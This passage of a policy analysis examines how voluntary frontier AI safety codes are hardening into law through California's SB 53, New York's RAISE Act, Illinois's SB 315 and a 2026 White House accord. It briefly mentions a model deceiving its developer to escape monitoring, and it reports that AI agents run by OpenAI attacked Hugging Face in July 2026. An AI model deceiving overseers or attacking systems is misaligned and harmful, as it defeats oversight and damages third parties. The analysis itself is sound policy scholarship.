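The incident deadlines apply to few events because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that earlier drafts would have required companies to report more.

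The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to file a required report, misleads the public about its compliance or violates its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention these developers.

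### Firms still write the substance

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards and secures its model weights, but it does not set a threshold or require a particular safeguard. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* makes the law sound stricter than it is by listing independent assessments among the things a framework must include. The statute only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess risk.

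A company can also revise its framework without anyone's permission. Suppose its framework rules out releasing a model that passes a test for biological weapons knowledge, and its newest model passes. Releasing the model would break the framework and could bring a fine. But the company could first raise the threshold, then release the model and publish its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 gives no official the power to reject those reasons.

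Critics can fairly object that this leaves the substance of AI safety as soft as before. Penalizing companies for breaking their frameworks may even make it softer, because they can reduce their risk of a penalty by promising less. The activist Marc Kasky's lawsuit against Nike created a similar incentive, and Nike responded by publishing less.

Defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins value SB 53 for generating evidence that could shape later policy, though Singer was a lead writer of the state report the law draws on. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The defenders' argument is close to Abbott and Snidal's case for learning before legislating, except that the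 duty to disclose is already binding.

The defense depends on useful evidence reaching the people who would write the later rules. Companies may redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish. The state keeps individual incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Because the law defines incidents narrowly, officials will learn little about near misses. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law each year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. Still, outsiders can now compare every large developer's framework and see each material change, which the voluntary system did not guarantee.

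In February 2026 the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had agreed with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March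 2026.

New York's amendments made its law more precise but less demanding. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the RAISE Act's original text with one modeled on SB 53, and repeated California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. It also dropped the general ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

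The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, whereas California's law requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each one. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that this office may add reporting or publication rules, a power no California agency has under SB 53.

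Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It has the same thresholds as the other two laws, the same 72-hour deadline as New York's, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must file disclosure statements from 2027 and publish frameworks from 2028.

SB 315 is also the first American law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

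An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. The Illinois auditor checks only whether a company has complied with the law and with the framework the company wrote for itself, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

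Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the people who would do such checks. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and a developer could use the certificate as a defense if sued over an injury. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. As introduced, neither bill required developers to hire an auditor. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to have both the auditing experience and the technical knowledge that Illinois requires, a practical problem that AB 1405 does address.

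Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws amount to a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the Illinois law an addition to an "emerging patchwork". The laws take a common approach to frameworks but differ on audits, incident deadlines and registration.

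### The White House accord and proposals in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, assessments by an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

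The accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Unlike Illinois law, the quoted passages neither set a schedule for outside assessments nor require companies to publish the results. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

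Members of Congress had already proposed codification. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make frameworks compulsory nationwide, require audits every six months and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would also stop states from regulating how companies develop AI for three years. The federal audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

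Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Neither proposal had become law by the end of that month, and the Trump administration had tried to override state AI laws only through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The three state laws therefore remained on the books.

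### Scoring the instruments

The table rates each instrument on the three dimensions of legalization. The ratings are judgments based on the texts, and "moderate" covers a wide range.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low: companies joined voluntarily and faced no penalty | Low: broad aims such as testing before release | Low: no outside body checked compliance |
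| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Low: voluntary | Low: a firm publication date, but companies set the thresholds | Low: no outside body judged the frameworks |
| Company frameworks alone | Low: a company can rewrite its own | Moderate: some specify tests and safeguards | Low: the company interprets its own text |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | High: binding, with fines | Low: general duties such as reporting "without undue delay" | High: the Commission can investigate and fine |
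| EU code of practice, 2025 | Moderate: joining is voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with the act | Moderate: detailed steps and deadlines, but signatories set their own risk tiers | Moderate: the AI Office reviews frameworks but enforces the act, not the code |
| California SB 53 | High: binding, with fines | Moderate: exact deadlines, but companies write the frameworks | Moderate: the attorney general can sue, but no agency sets the content of frameworks |
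| New York RAISE Act | High: binding, with fines | Moderate: as in California, with slightly firmer wording | High: a dedicated office can add rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | High: binding, with fines | Moderate: as in California, plus detailed audit terms | High: outside auditors check compliance and the attorney general can sue |
| White House accord, 2026 | Low: no legal duties | Low: four types of control, but no common method | Low: no public body enforces it |

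### Which of these count as hardening

California's law is a clear case of hardening. Companies published frameworks voluntarily, the legislature cited that practice in its findings, and the statute made it compulsory. Canada's privacy law copied the principles of a voluntary code into statute, whereas California copied the practice of having a framework and left the principles to each company. California's law increased obligation and delegation, but it increased precision mainly for reporting. New York and Illinois extended this kind of hardening, and Illinois went further by requiring companies to pay for outside review rather than only describe it.

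The AI Act came before the EU code, so the code did not harden into the act. The code makes an existing law more precise, much as European courts did with competition rules. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a voluntary code came before a statute on the same subject. Individual practices did harden a little, though. Writing a safety framework was once purely a company's choice, and it is now part of a recognized way to comply with a binding act.

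The federal accord is not hardening. It specifies in more detail than the 2023 commitments who inside and outside a company should check its controls, but obligation and delegation are still low. Federal policy has softened since 2024, when developers had to report their safety tests to the government.

A company's promises under the accord could still become enforceable through state law. If the company writes them into its California framework and breaks them while that version is in force, the attorney general can seek a fine.

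## Which triggers are visible for frontier AI codes

Three American states have already turned part of the frontier AI codes into law. The table rates how visible each known trigger was by early December 2026. "Present" means the trigger exists in much the same form as in industries where statutes followed, and "partial" means an important element is missing. Veto points are obstacles rather than triggers, but they affect how much the triggers can achieve.

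| Trigger or obstacle | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measured noncompliance | Partial | Outside researchers have found large gaps, but no government monitors the pledges |
| Announced legal consequence for missing a target | Absent | No government has attached one to a voluntary AI code |
| Crisis | Present | OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, after all three states had acted |
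| Harmonization | Present | State laws differ, and companies want national rules |
| Litigation | Partial | States have sued OpenAI, but no ruling has yet given a frontier AI code legal weight |
| Veto points | Present | The president opposes strict laws, and Congress is unlikely to be able to override him |

### Measured noncompliance

The most detailed audit covers the eight commitments that companies made at the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that joined in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company.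 They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government. No company met all 30 indicators, so the compliance rate would have been zero under the all-or-nothing rule Germany used in its human rights survey.

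Some of the averages are misleading. Companies scored 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no such models and received the points automatically. The average for protecting model weights is very low, though the paper gives it as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the tables.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, though it may still have done so. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Wang and colleagues also scored generously where a commitment was vague, giving credit for minimal steps. They had no baseline, so they couldn't tell whether the pledges had changed companies' conduct. The study is therefore better evidence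 of poor accountability than of noncompliance.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, cites three other audits:

- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism.
- Project Midas's tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.
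- SaferAI rated companies' risk management and gave the best one 34%.

Of these, only the Seoul tracker grades companies against their own promises. The other two apply the auditors' views of good practice, so a company could score badly on them without breaking any promise.

No official body checks whether companies keep their White House or Seoul commitments. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five developers before release, but it assesses what the models can do, not whether the companies have kept their pledges. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six AI governance arrangements and, in its single author's judgment, voluntary commitments were the weakest in design, although they were the mechanism operating for the most capable systems. State laws now supplement these commitments.

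Measured failure probably did not produce the first state law. California's SB 53 was already close to passing when Wang and colleagues published their study in August 2025, and the legislature's findings cited companies' existing practice as well as gaps in their reporting.

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. If Anthropic continued development with neither adequate safeguards nor a significant lead, an auditor applying the new policy would find no breach, although the same conduct would have broken the old pledge. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments,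 in which companies promised restraint regardless of what competitors do.

Anthropic still showed caution in April 2026, however, when it withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find security flaws in software. CSIS considers the decision consistent with the Seoul commitments but points out that no authority could have compelled it. Germany's survey was a stronger test partly because the government set the target, so companies could not lower it when they fell short.

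### The July 2026 attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The attack could not have triggered any of the three state laws. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026. Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack began.

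The attack can't explain the origin of the main federal bill either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft on 4 June, more than a month before the attack. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The attack may have drawn attention to the bill, but its main ideas already existed.

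Governments responded to the attack, as the table shows. The table draws on MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and reports of the later lawsuit.

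| Date in 2026 | Official action | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack | Warning of possible legal action |
| September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation | Use of existing law |
| September | Attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers | Request for a statute |
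| By 1 October | Newsom signed an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents | Executive action |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord | Soft law |
| About 1 October | Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena | Use of existing law |
| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | Use of existing law |

Newsom also signed two bills around this time to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News. These would count as hardening caused by the crisis only if lawmakers wrote or substantially changed them after July, which the timing of the signing alone doesn't establish.

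The attack exposed a gap in SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act may be the best sign so far of a crisis effect on legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. The disclosure and audit duties have little to do with the attack. Several other proposals concern agents more directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh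 Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents. Another proposal would direct a federal agency to write security standards for organizations that use agents.

The federal government had already responded to one alarming development in 2026 with a voluntary scheme. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, a senior White House adviser said that the administration might require companies to prove future models safe before release. The executive order that followed in June only created a framework for companies to volunteer their models for government testing. The administration also issued a binding export-control directive that month, but it restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models rather than setting a general safety standard.

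Five months may be too short to judge the attack's effect on federal law. Congress took almost two years to act after the 2003 blackout. The offshore drilling regulator moved much faster after Deepwater Horizon, but it already had the legal authority. No federal agency has similar general authority over AI developers' safety practices.

### Demand for one national law

Differences between state laws have given companies a reason to seek a federal law. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

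Reducing differences between state laws is only one possible motive. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before any of the three states had legislated. By September 2026, OpenAI was also under investigation over the attack, so supporting regulation could have improved its reputation. A national law would also benefit OpenAI by imposing similar costs on its competitors.

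The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues on economic grounds for a single standard. It counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so most of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

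The number of state AI bills overstates the problem for frontier developers, because the bills cover a wide range of subjects. CSIS found that the frontier safety bills had grown more alike as they moved through legislatures. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, cited conflicting age-verification rules as an example of the burden on companies. Those rules can be a problem for online services, but they are not evidence that the frontier safety laws conflict.

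As with car emissions, companies want a national law mainly if it also stops states from going further, but such a law has proved hard to get through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the June 2026 House draft. By November Trahan wanted the FRONTIER Act to set only a national minimum ("floor preemption").

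Schruers said at the debate that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want a consistent national approach. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Companies' response to Trahan's version should help show what they want most. If they support a strict national law only when it blocks stricter state laws, they are seeking harmonization mainly to get weaker rules.

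### Lawsuits and investigations

Most lawsuits over harm from AI chatbots have little to do with the frontier AI codes. In 2025 a private lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that in September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done since the suit. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing the company over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults. California had by then passed a law on children's use of companion chatbots. The lawsuits may have contributed to that law, but it does not address catastrophic risk.

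Litigation can also give campaigners new evidence. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organizations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement that had allowed OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit company. The coalition cited evidence from Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). That dispute concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, not its safety framework.

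California's November lawsuit is more relevant to the codes. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its model testing. The state also claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

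Like Marc Kasky's lawsuit against Nike, the deception claim treats a company's voluntary statements as grounds for liability. SB 53 could make such claims more common. When it passed, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues warned in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the frameworks companies must publish might also be subject to California's false advertising law.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and said it would work towards industry-wide standards. It had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Unlike a court order against OpenAI, a statute would also bind its competitors, so the lawsuit may make the company more willing to accept legislation. However, no offer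 comparable to the cigarette makers' 1997 settlement proposal has emerged.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* notes that these inquiries intensified just as companies were starting to adopt the voluntary White House accord. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack did not start it.

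None of these cases has yet led a court to use a frontier AI code as the standard of reasonable care. California's case might, but it could also be settled or decided on general principles unrelated to the codes.

### Who can block a law

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 is the clearest example of a veto player stopping a frontier AI law. Eight members of Congress from California had taken the unusual step of opposing the state bill. In his veto message, Newsom argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

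That argument does not explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, because SB 53 also focuses on the largest models. SB 53's lighter burden on developers is a better explanation, since the bill left out the shutdown and liability provisions that critics of SB 1047 had attacked.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed and weakened legislation. He commissioned an expert report, which emphasized transparency, and the legislature used it in writing SB 53. After the attack on Hugging Face, SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, argued that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill defined reportable harm more broadly than SB 53, though this doesn't mean it would have prevented the attack.

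The White House has also influenced state bills. Utah's HB 286 resembled SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, public safety plans and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It also required some chatbot companies to publish child protection plans. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate.

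Opposition from outside a legislature does not always stop a bill. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's Democratic governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. Republican legislators in Utah had more reason to listen to a Republican president than he had to listen to CCIA.

The November 2026 elections changed the veto players in Congress. From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat supported a frontier AI bill, it would still need four more votes to reach the 60 needed in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, assuming everyone voted.

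Voters may have made some Republicans more willing to compromise. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on their choice of candidate. But the question combined AI with data centers, and people who object to a data center near their home may have no view on safety frameworks. Democrats are also divided over how to organize the work, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it could take over some of their responsibilities.

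Some state governments now have fewer veto points. Democrats gained full control of six more states in the same elections, which should make it easier for them to pass frontier AI laws if they want to.

### Why modest bills passed

CSIS concludes that state bills close to existing industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. A simple explanation, from the veto-player model, is that reluctant governors and legislators accepted small changes and rejected large ones. Lawmakers in New York and California, for example, removed mandatory outside audits from their bills, and New York's also dropped a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

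The evidence for CSIS's conclusion is limited. CSIS compared six state bills up to June 2026, of which three had passed, two were pending, and only SB 1047 had been vetoed. Most of the support for the pattern therefore comes from provisions that lawmakers deleted rather than from bills that failed. The pattern also has exceptions in both directions. Illinois passed its law with mandatory audits, while Utah's fairly modest bill died.

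Imitation could explain much of the same pattern. CSIS suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect", because legislators in other states could copy a text already negotiated with industry. Many companies, researchers and campaign groups also took part in several of the debates. If legislators mainly copied California, the similar laws in New York and Illinois are not independent evidence that industry practice limits what can pass.

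A more favorable interpretation is that lawmakers were learning. They began with practices that companies had already tried, and Illinois then added audits. This fits the theory that soft law helps governments discover which rules work. But learning does not explain why opponents fought so hard against audits, or why the White House rejected a disclosure bill in Utah. Bargaining and imitation probably explain more of the outcome so far.

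Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027. The bill failed before the attack on Hugging Face. If the same legislature later passes a similar one, that would be better evidence of a crisis effect than any of the three existing state laws. It would not be conclusive, because the Senate's membership has changed and Fiefia now has a vote there.
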